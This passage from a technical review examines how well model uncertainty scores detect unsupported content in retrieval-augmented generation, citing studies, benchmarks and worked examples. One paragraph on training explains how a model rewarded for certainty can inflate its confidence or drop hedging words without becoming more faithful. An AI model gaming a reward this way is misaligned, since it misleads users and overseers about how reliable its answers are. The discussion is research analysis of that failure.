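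Certainty accounts for only part of this result. The system used it to decide which translations to replace, but chose the replacements with COMET-QE, which scores a translation against its source. Choosing them by log-probability gave slightly worse results. The 85% also depends on which translations the system flags. Dale and colleagues tried the same kind of rewriting on 200 harder sentences, of which 55% had hallucinated translations. When they used COMET-QE to choose the replacements, the share of correct translations rose from 20% to 54%, and 22% were still hallucinated.

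### Why translation suits the signal

In translation, the source almost completely determines the content of the output. The wording can vary, but the model doesn't choose which facts to mention, as it does in dialogue, where that choice lowers the probability of good replies. A small model trained only on sentence pairs is unlikely to add Presley's birth year from memory, so confident true additions should be rare. The hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues counted were also gross failures, which are easier to detect than a single unsupported date.

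Even in translation, a model's probability score can fail to detect hallucinations when the text differs from its training data. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested models trained mostly on news and similar text. The score had an AUROC of 0.38 on European Union legislation translated from German into English, which is worse than guessing, and 0.50 on TED talks translated from English into Chinese, which is no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found faithful translations that scored low because they contained rare words, and hallucinated ones that scored high because they consisted mostly of common words. A threshold that works for news could therefore reject good legal translations and accept bad ones.

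### Risk and coverage

Selective generation means returning a response only when its certainty reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs that receive a response, and its risk is the share of returned responses that are hallucinated. Suppose a system generates ten responses. Six are faithful, with certainties of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.43, and four are hallucinated, with certainties of 0.80, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.20.

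| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Faithful responses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% (4 of 10) | 0 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 25% (2 of 8) | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 17% (1 of 6) | 1 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0% (0 of 3) | 3 |

The lowest threshold removes two hallucinations without removing any faithful responses. A threshold of 0.80 removes the last hallucination, but it also removes three faithful responses with lower certainty, half of the faithful responses. This happens despite the score's respectable AUROC of 0.83.

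A better score would help, but only up to a limit, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives as a formula. Let μ be the risk when the system answers everything and α the highest acceptable risk. If μ is above α, the system must withhold at least this share of responses:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The formula assumes a perfect score, with which only hallucinated responses are withheld. If a share a of all responses is withheld, the remaining risk is (μ − a)/(1 − a), and setting this equal to α gives the limit. In the example, meeting a 10% target with a perfect score requires withholding at least 0.30/0.90, or 33%, of responses, while meeting it with the actual score required withholding 70%.

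Kotte applied the formula to several tasks, counting errors rather than unsupported content. A 72-billion-parameter model extracting names from news text had an average error of 24%, so it must withhold at least 16% of its outputs to reach a 10% error target. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average error of 42% and must withhold at least 36%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the models answered from memory, the average error was 80%, which requires withholding at least 78%. A developer can do this calculation before building anything, and may find that they need a better model or search system more than a better threshold.

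### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 10% risk on one set of responses may give more on the next. Conformal methods allow for this by setting the threshold on labeled data with a safety margin. In the version that Kotte describes, the developer labels a calibration set of responses. The program starts with the strictest threshold that enough of them pass. Among the n responses that pass, it measures the risk and adds

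√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the total is no higher than the target, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the lowest threshold that passed.

With δ = 0.1 and 500 responses above the threshold, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires a measured risk of at most 4.5%. With 100 responses the margin is 12.2 points, and the threshold fails even if none of them is hallucinated. Other formulas give smaller margins. With this margin, Kotte could certify a threshold for strict targets in 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and with the best alternative in 80. Most combinations failed with either margin, largely because the models made too many errors to begin with.

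When certification succeeds, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the calibration set has produced a threshold whose risk on future responses is no higher than α. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this risk is an average over inputs. If 80% of the returned responses concern short manuals and have a risk of 5%, and 20% concern long contracts and have a risk of 30%, the average is 10%, so a 10% limit is met even though responses about contracts have three times that risk. The guarantee also depends on the labels, so it doesn't limit true additions, such as Presley's birth year, if the labeler passes them.

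The guarantee requires the calibration examples and new inputs to be exchangeable, which in practice means they must come from the same mix. A company breaks this assumption if it calibrates on manuals and then adds contracts, or if it changes its search system or its model. In 16 cases, Kotte applied a threshold from one dataset to another whose error rate was above the target, and the risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold from feedback on each output didn't prevent this at any of the adjustment speeds tested. A separate monitor that saw the correct labels rightly certified none of the 16, but a working system rarely has those labels.

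Conformal thresholds can also filter the passages before the model writes anything. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, took ten passages per question and set the threshold so that 90% of the correct passages in the calibration data would score above it. This guarantees that the filter keeps most correct passages, but it may keep many irrelevant ones too. If it keeps 900 of 1,000 correct passages along with 900 irrelevant ones, it meets the guarantee even though half of the passages it keeps are irrelevant. Geissler and colleagues also describe the guarantee as meaning that most of the kept passages are correct, which their procedure does not support.

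About 90% of questions should then have at least one passage above the threshold. On two sets of financial questions, the figures were only 61% and 76%, because the search often failed to include a correct passage among the ten it returned. Filtering lowered the share of answers that a language model judged consistent with the reference from 65% to 50% on one of these sets and from 60% to 50% on the other. On a set of expert questions, where the search worked well, filtering raised this share from 53% to 60%.

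A system can weaken or delete doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole response. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a conformal method that replaces a claim with less specific ones until it meets the guarantee. For example, "born in Tupelo" might become "born in Mississippi". Deleting claims can fail under the same change in data. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), researchers replaced some true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones written by another model. Accuracy after filtering fell below the promised level, and a much stricter setting restored it only by deleting much of the content.

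### Searching when the model is unsure

Low certainty can also trigger a search. In the simplest design, the model answers from memory, and the system retrieves passages only if the certainty of that answer is low. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight more elaborate systems, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. These are the results for one of the simplest scores, the mean entropy of the answer's tokens:

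| Dataset | Accuracy, never searching (%) | Accuracy, always searching (%) | Accuracy, searching when unsure (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 0.30 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 0.88 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 0.95 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

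On TriviaQA, the system avoided 70% of searches and was more accurate than when it searched for every question. On the last three datasets, whose questions require combining several facts, it avoided almost no searches because the model's certainty was nearly always low. With 500 questions per dataset, most of the differences in accuracy between this system and always searching are too small to distinguish from chance.

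The elaborate systems sometimes did better on those harder questions by searching repeatedly. DRAGIN, which monitors token probabilities as the model writes, reached 45.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it made 5.8 model calls and 2.9 searches per question. Using mean entropy to decide when to search took 1.9 model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report similarly few calls for scores based on agreement, but these counts apparently leave out the extra samples those scores require.

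*SUGAR* (Zubkova, Park and Lee, 2025) uses semantic entropy to decide whether to search and how many times. The model first generates ten answers from memory. The system then answers without searching if their entropy is low, searches once if it is moderate, and searches several times if it is high. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on TriviaQA was 55.5% without searching, 58.5% with one search for every question and 69.0% with SUGAR. On SQuAD the three figures were 18.3%, 22.8% and 50.8%. SUGAR averaged 0.91 searches per question over the two datasets, about 9% fewer than searching once for every question.

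Deciding when to search can't explain all of the SQuAD gain, because even a perfect choice between the answers with and without a search would be right on at most 41% of the questions, the sum of the two accuracies. Repeated searches or some other difference in the setup must explain the rest. In the main tests, SUGAR also took 3.1 times as long as a single search on TriviaQA and 5.1 times as long on HotpotQA, mainly because of the ten samples.

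A stricter test compares such a trigger with simple rules that use the same amount of retrieval. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, used mean log-probability to decide whether a model should read zero, one or five passages. The simple rules either read a fixed number of passages for every question or chose at random between two numbers. When the system was limited to an average of half a passage per question, the certainty-based rule beat the best simple rule in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

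With a larger budget, a perfect trigger for searching beats always searching or never searching, whichever is better, by the smaller of two shares of all answers: those that passages correct and those that they spoil. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, five passages from Wikipedia corrected 14.7% of answers and spoiled 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could gain 13.2 points. The certainty trigger gained 5.1 points over the best simple rule at a budget of two passages. When the passages came from small collections that usually contained the answer, they spoiled only 3.7% of answers, and the certainty trigger gained 1.1 points.

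Certainty was useful for deciding whether to read a first passage but not for deciding how many to read. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low certainty distinguished answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. When the number of passages increased from one to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58. This casts some doubt on SUGAR's use of entropy to choose between one search and several, although Dong and colleagues tested a different score and added passages rather than searches.

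Answering from memory also takes time. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA it took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for searching Wikipedia and answering from one passage. A trigger that answers from memory first would have to skip 81% of searches to be faster than always reading one passage. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equal time, certainty kept an advantage in three of the seven settings, and all three used Wikipedia passages that often harmed the answers.

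Some triggers need less computation. *Retrieval as a Decision* presents one that uses only the first few tokens of a draft written without passages. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) presents another that checks each step of a reasoning model's work, partly by asking the model to rate its confidence. This adds 8% overhead to reasoning, whereas full semantic entropy would add 500% to 2,000%.

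Sampling may still justify the extra computation when token probabilities are uninformative. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave four different answers, so the system passed the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which answered correctly. Ordinary sampling from that distribution would almost always repeat the same answer, so the samples were presumably generated with different settings.

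All these tests measure whether answers are correct, but when a confident model skips the search, its answer comes entirely from parametric knowledge and has no source to support it. That is acceptable for trivia, but it defeats the purpose of a system that must answer from a company's own documents. Such a system should run the first search even when the model is certain, and it could still use low certainty to trigger a second.

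### Training a model to abstain

A threshold works from outside the model. Developers can also train the model itself to recognize when it should not answer. Lu, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *On Controlling Fallback Responses for Grounded Dialogue Generation*, did this with the film conversations in CMU-DoG. They made unanswerable examples by swapping passages between conversations and pairing each with a reply that admits ignorance. Their model first outputs a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" and then writes a reply to match. The test set had 18,921 examples, half of each kind:

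| Method | Said "I don't know" to answerable examples | Said "I don't know" to unanswerable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,957 (42%) | 7,767 (82%) |
| Separate classifier chooses the marker | 2,640 (28%) | 8,945 (95%) |
| Model generates the marker | 744 (8%) | 8,719 (92%) |

The labels in this training record whether the passage belongs to the conversation, not how certain the model was, so the model learns something about the source from them. They are still crude, because Lu and colleagues treated every original example as answerable, although linguists found unsupported content in two thirds of the CMU-DoG replies they checked. The model may therefore have learned to answer whenever the passage looks right and then add content the passage doesn't support. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because it compared the variety of the replies and their overlap with human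 ones. Self-RAG, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), trains a model to produce more detailed markers, which indicate whether it needs a search, whether a passage is relevant and whether the answer has support.

Certainty could provide training labels without annotators. A program would sample several responses to each training input, keep the usual answer if they agree, and replace it with "I don't know" if they don't. This should work when the model lacks the answer and its samples differ. But if every sample gives 1935 as Presley's birth year, the program would train the model to give that year even when the passage contains no date.

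Using certainty as a reward is riskier, because the model can raise its certainty without using the source any better. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to Tupelo and 0.4 to Memphis, and the reward is the log-probability of the answer it gives. Its average reward is −0.67. Moving all the probability to either city raises the reward to zero, and every answer would then pass any certainty threshold. Rewarding confident wording has a similar flaw, since a model can learn to drop "I think" without becoming any more certain. Overconfidence can develop even without such a reward, as Nakkiran and colleagues found in models trained on human preferences.

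Penalizing confident errors, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, removes the incentive for a model to be certain whether or not it is right. However, this requires judging each answer, and the criterion determines what the model learns. If the reward depends on truth, the model can still get it by adding the correct birth year from memory when the source omits it. Discouraging that requires comparing each answer with the source.

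## How well certainty detects unsupported responses

Withholding or replacing low-certainty responses helps only if those responses go beyond the source. Most of the tests described so far measured whether answers were correct. Agnimo and colleagues directly tested whether the source supported the response, along with three kinds of error that involve no source. Many scores that detected wrong answers from memory were of little or no use for detecting whether a response was faithful to its source.

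### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

The 46 uncertainty estimators cover nearly every approach discussed so far, including token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, the model's internal activity and the model's own verdict on its answer. The team applied them to Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B on four tasks:

- *RAGTruth* tests faithfulness to a source, using 1,959 human-labeled responses per model.
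- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions that the models answer from memory.
- LongWiki asks for long answers from memory.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the error is failing to say that they don't exist.

A language model judged the responses in the last three tasks.

The human labels in *RAGTruth* apply to specific responses, so newly generated responses would have no labels. The team instead recovered token probabilities for the existing responses by teacher forcing, which means running each response back through the model that wrote it. This requires the model's weights, so the team could not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They also left out the largest Llama 2.

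Scoring the responses with a different open model would avoid that restriction. But *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting hallucinations in RAG, leaves uncertainty scores out of its *RAGTruth* results because a substitute model's uncertainty is a poor match for the original model's.

These are average AUROCs across the three models for some of the estimators and for a token count. AttentionScore is computed from the model's attention weights.

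| Score | *RAGTruth* | Short answers | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
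| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The signal was weakest on *RAGTruth*. Only five of the 46 estimators averaged above 0.55 there, compared with 36 on short answers. LUQ, one of the best estimators for long answers from memory, was among the worst on *RAGTruth*.

The long-answer column needs some caution because its labels measure more than hallucination. A response counts as an error if it contains too few supported claims, even if none of its claims is false. For example, a response with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones is an error. Under this rule, 1,729 of Llama 2 13B's 1,999 responses counted as errors, but only 1,262 had fewer than half of their claims supported.

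### Rankings that don't carry over

A developer who finds the best estimator on one task can't count on it being the best on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared estimator rankings across tasks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With the model fixed, the average tau between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13. If there are no ties, two tasks agreed on which of two estimators was better only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

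Estimator rankings carried over better between models on the same task. Tau was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 on *RAGTruth*, meaning that the rankings agreed on about two thirds of pairs of estimators. A test on the right task may therefore still pick the wrong estimator if it uses a different model.

The same estimators tended to rank worst across tasks and models, while the top ranks varied more. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response's internal representation is compared with a reference set, was among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Its average AUROC on *RAGTruth* was 0.27, so responses that looked typical were more often hallucinated. Reversing the score would give 0.73, higher than any *RAGTruth* figure in the table.

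That result would need testing on new data, and it may have little to do with certainty. These AUROCs pool *RAGTruth*'s three tasks, so a score can have a high or low AUROC just because it separates the business overviews, which are prone to hallucination, from the other responses. This may have happened with the ReDeEP detector.

### Length as a confounder

The averages also hide large differences between models on *RAGTruth*:

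| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| AUROC, summed log-probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, perplexity | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| AUROC, AttentionScore | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, number of tokens | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in a response detected hallucination better than any of the 46 estimators. When Agnimo and colleagues divided this model's responses into fifths by length, the hallucination rate was 0.27 in the shortest fifth and 0.85 in the longest, partly because a longer response contains more claims that may lack support. The mix of tasks may also contribute, if overviews tend to be longer.

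A difference this large can give a score a high AUROC even if the score can't distinguish between responses in the same length group. For example, if a test contained only the shortest and longest fifths, a score that gave every short response one value and every long response a higher one would have an AUROC of 0.79.

Since the summed log-probability falls as responses get longer, its AUROC of 0.63 on Llama 2 13B could come from length alone. To check, Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into fifths by length and computed the AUROC within each. For Mistral 7B, the sum and claim-conditioned probability remained informative in all five, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75. For both Llama 2 models, these two measures were near or below chance. The average AUROC for token count also fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 within the fifths, as expected when responses have similar lengths.

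Length probably also explains why perplexity did worse than guessing on the Llama models. Length-normalized scores tend to make long responses look slightly more certain, so if long responses are also hallucinated more often, hallucinated responses can score as more certain than supported ones. This makes it risky to set a threshold on probabilistic certainty across different inputs. The result is less relevant to choosing among candidates for the same input, as P-CRR does, because those candidates share a source and often have similar lengths.

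AttentionScore is harder to interpret. Its correlation with token count is 0.61, possibly because it sums contributions from all the tokens. But for Llama 2 13B, its AUROC rose from 0.50 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.77 in the longest fifth, so in long responses it detects something besides length. Mistral 7B showed no such trend.

Length predicts hallucination, and a developer who only wants to know which responses need checking can use it with almost no extra computation. But it is a poor basis for withholding responses, because the system would mostly refuse requests that require a long answer. Length also doesn't show whether the model's certainty depends on the source.

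### Small errors and missing support

Most of the text in a hallucinated response is usually faithful. For each of the three models, annotators marked less than a tenth of the tokens in more than half of the hallucinated responses. If a response of average length (194 tokens) contains a four-token date that the source doesn't support, the other 190 tokens supply 98% of the terms in the mean log-probability. Ordinary variation in the wording of those tokens can easily outweigh the date's effect on the mean.

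The kind of error matters too. Agnimo and colleagues repeated the *RAGTruth* test, counting only contradictions of the source as errors, and then only additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The best AUROC that any estimator achieved was:

| Error | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Unsupported additions | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

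Additions were harder to detect in all three models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 45 estimators, chosen after the fact. Additions may be harder to detect because models make some of them from memory with high certainty, as with Presley's birth year, although the labels don't record which additions were true.

### Length bias in the labels

People labeled the hallucinated responses in *RAGTruth*, so the link between length and hallucination is unlikely to come from the labeling method. Many other tests of uncertainty label answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that length can bias these labels as well as the uncertainty scores.

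A common measure for labeling answers is ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. The F1 version of ROUGE-L, which balances these two proportions, gives 0.29. This is below the usual cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, so the program labels the correct answer wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower summed log-probability, so the score appears to have detected an error when both the label and the score reflect only the answer's length.

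Random label errors do less harm. Let a be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, Santilli and colleagues' derivation simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.85, a true AUROC of 0.70 would measure as 0.64 and a true AUROC of 0.60 as 0.57. Every estimator's AUROC moves toward 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as a + b is above 1. If the errors depend on something that also affects the score, some estimators gain and others lose, and testing on more examples doesn't correct the ranking.

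Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labeling answers, on four models and four sets of questions. Answer length, measured in tokens or characters, did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but did worst when language models judged the answers. The language models' labels also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

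*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of labels can change measured AUROC. For Mistral 7B answering search queries from memory, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o mini. This is a fall of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73.

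Judges also make errors, but these seem to affect rankings less. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the judge for their three tasks without a source, the new rankings of the estimators still correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or higher. This held even for Mistral 7B's long answers, where the two judges agreed on only 72% of the labels.

### What an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 means in practice

AUROC doesn't show how many of the flagged responses are really hallucinated. That share, called precision, also depends on how common hallucination is. Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are hallucinated, and the developer sets the threshold to catch half of those. If uncertainty is normally distributed with the same variance in hallucinated and faithful responses, the results are:

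| AUROC | Hallucinated responses flagged | Faithful responses flagged | Precision | Hallucination rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 324 | 13% | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 206 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 105 | 32% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 31 | 61% | 5.4% |

With an AUROC of 0.6, the system would withhold 374 responses to lower the hallucination rate from 10% to 8%. With an AUROC of 0.7, it would still withhold four faithful responses for every hallucinated one. Few users would accept that, but such a certainty score could help decide which responses a slower, more accurate checker should examine first.

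The same AUROC scores give much higher precision on a test where hallucination is common. If 600 of the 1,000 responses were hallucinated, close to the rate in *RAGTruth*, precision would be 68% for an AUROC of 0.6 and 77% for 0.7, but flagging responses at random would give 60%. Precision on such a test is therefore a poor guide to precision on a system that rarely hallucinates.

### Newer models and edited answers

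The three models that Agnimo and colleagues tested are small and were released in 2023. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested newer models, up to Qwen2.5 14B, and got much higher scores. They prompted models to put one unsupported detail into an answer, such as a different date or a plausible extra fact, and kept the answer if a judge agreed that the source didn't support it. They then matched faithful and hallucinated answers by length, so that length alone had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across all combinations of four models and two question sets.

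This shows that perplexity can detect unsupported content when length doesn't interfere. However, the test is easier than real use because the models were asked to write the unsupported details, whereas they produce natural hallucinations without being asked. Without the request, they would usually have written something else, so many of these details should be improbable.

On 875 human-labeled answers from *RAGTruth*, perplexity's detection score averaged only 0.58. Ansari and Agrahari computed perplexity with models that hadn't written those answers, which may have lowered the score. Perplexity also failed on some natural answers when the model received only one retrieved passage.

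In the test with edited answers, a strict threshold on perplexity typically caught 37% of the hallucinated answers with a precision of at least 95%. If half of the test answers were hallucinated, as the matching suggests, the threshold's precision would fall to about 68% in a system that hallucinates in 10% of its answers.

None of these studies tests a model close in size to the leading systems of late 2026. Larger models store more facts, so they may add more from memory with high certainty, but they may also follow the source more closely. The results for small models don't show which effect is stronger.

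### Images

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) studies systems that use retrieved text to answer questions about a picture, such as where the bird in a photograph commonly lives. Standard uncertainty scores often did poorly. The paper's own method, LeMUQ, trains a small network on the answer's token probabilities, including those computed with the image or the text removed. Its average AUROC was 0.88 when the training and test data came from the same setup, 3.8% better than earlier methods.

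The advantage mostly held when the search system or dataset changed, but results were mixed when the model that generated the answers changed. Agnimo and colleagues found the same difficulty on *RAGTruth*, and training the score didn't remove it. The two models tested were again small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

LeMUQ was also trained to predict whether an answer exactly matched a reference, not whether the image or text supported it. A matching answer counts as a success even if the model recalled it from memory, and a few extra words turn a correct answer into a failure. A score trained this way could therefore penalize long answers, the bias that Santilli and colleagues describe.

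### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, searching, running tools and acting on the results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence in their own work did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Much like response length on *RAGTruth*, the step number is a trivial baseline that a useful score has to beat.

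Accurate confidence at each step would not be enough either, because it doesn't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is 90% confident in each, and that confidence is accurate, so it gets each step right in 90% of runs. If errors occur independently, it gets all ten right in 35% of runs. If all the errors fall in the same runs, the figure is 90%, and if every run contains exactly one error, it is zero.

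In the tests, errors at different steps of a task were related. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, when the agent was relying on many of its own earlier outputs. An agent that misreads a document at step 3 and writes a mistaken note may treat that note as the source at step 30. Its response could then agree with the note and have high certainty, even though the original document doesn't support the response.

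## Why a confident response can still be unsupported

Length and the small size of most errors explain part of the weak results on *RAGTruth*. A more basic problem is that a certainty score measures how well a response fits everything that shapes the model's predictions, including its training, while faithfulness concerns only the source. The probability of a response y is p(y | q, c; θ), where q is the question, c is the source and θ is the set of parameters learned in training. Changing θ can raise that probability without changing whether c supports y.

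A simplified formula shows when this matters. Real models mix the source and their training in more complicated ways, but suppose that

p(y) = w × (probability based on the source) + (1 − w) × (probability based on memory)

where w is 0.8 if the passage answers the question and 0 if it doesn't. Four replies about Presley then have these probabilities:

| Passage | Reply | Probability from memory | Total probability | Supported? |
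|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives his birth year, 1935 | 1935 | 0.95 | 0.99 | yes |
| gives his birth year, 1935 | 1940 | 0.01 | 0.002 | no |
| gives no birth year | 1935 | 0.95 | 0.95 | no |
| names his first school | the school | 0 | 0.80 | yes |

When the passage contains the year, a wrong year is very improbable, so it is easy to detect from its low certainty. When the passage omits the year, the model can still supply it from memory with a probability of 0.95. The school is in the passage, but the model never learned it and gives it a lower probability. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the unsupported year and reject the supported school.

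### How a document should change uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues compare a model's uncertainty about a question before and after it receives a document. They propose five axioms, or requirements that any reasonable uncertainty score should meet. Their main example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford, not Wembley. The last row of the table pairs the same stadium document with a different question, about who wrote *The Origin of Species*.

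| Axiom | Answer without the document | Answer with it | Document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | supports the answer | fall |
| Negatively consistent | Wembley | Wembley | contradicts the answer | rise |
| Positively changed | Wembley | Old Trafford | supports the new answer | fall |
| Negatively changed | Old Trafford | Wembley | contradicts the new answer | rise |
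| Neutrally consistent | Darwin | Darwin | is irrelevant | stay about the same |

The axioms assume that the document is correct and doesn't contradict itself. An answer the document supports is then true, and one it contradicts is false, so the first four axioms suit a test of faithfulness as well as a test of truth.

The fifth axiom is appropriate only if the score is meant to test whether an answer is true. A document about a football stadium does not support the answer "Darwin", so a faithfulness score should mark that answer as suspect. The axiom instead requires the score to stay the same as it was without the document, which is low if the model knows the answer well. A score could therefore satisfy all five axioms and still be low for Presley's birth year when the passage omits it.

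### What happened when models received a document

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of about 3,000 questions. They drew ten responses to each question at temperature 1. The table shows average uncertainty on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and things. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled responses, and the other three scores measure disagreement among those responses. The irrelevant document was chosen at random.

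| Score | Mistral: no document | Irrelevant | Relevant | Llama 2: no document | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Degree-based uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |

Every uncertainty score fell when the model received a document, even an irrelevant one. For Mistral, a random document reduced eccentricity as much as the relevant one did. Its eigenvalue score was 1.08 with either document, which means its ten responses had barely more than one meaning among them. A threshold chosen without documents would accept almost everything Mistral wrote once it had a document of any kind.

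The effect is not universal. On TriviaQA, an irrelevant document raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama 2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral, although the disagreement scores still fell. The prompts also differed, since only the one with a document limited the answer to ten tokens, which leaves less room for responses to differ.

Low uncertainty here does not always mean a confident wrong answer. On PopQA questions where Mistral gave the same answer with and without the random document, every score met the fifth axiom, so much of the average fall probably came from questions where the document changed the response. If Mistral replaced ten different guesses with ten similar refusals, its responses would agree more, but refusing would be a reasonable reaction to a useless document.

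In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a random document with each TriviaQA question. The instruction-tuned version declined to answer about 98% of the questions, including ones it could answer correctly without a document. The pretrained-only version declined just 4% of the questions it could answer without a document, and it answered 89% of them correctly from memory, with no support from the document it was given.

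Search systems rarely return random documents, however, and more often return passages on the right topic that lack the answer. When given such a passage, the instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer 62% of the questions it could answer without a passage, answered 30% wrongly and answered 8.5% correctly. The correct answers must have come from memory, and the wrong ones may have come from misleading text in the passage.

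The clearest violations in the tests by Soudani and colleagues involve contradictions. When Llama 2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on a PopQA question after reading the relevant document, its average eccentricity fell from 0.71 to 0.24, although the fourth axiom requires it to rise. Some of these cases may be less serious than they look, because the relevant document was only the opening summary of a Wikipedia page, which may not contain the answer, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy did rise when the model switched to a wrong answer.

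### Scaling uncertainty by support

Soudani and colleagues repair the scores by checking the answer against the document. Let r₁ be the answer without the document and r₂ the answer with it. E measures whether the two answers agree, and R measures how well the document supports an answer, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected uncertainty is

corrected U = (k₄ − α) × U, where α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(r₁) + k₃ × R(r₂)

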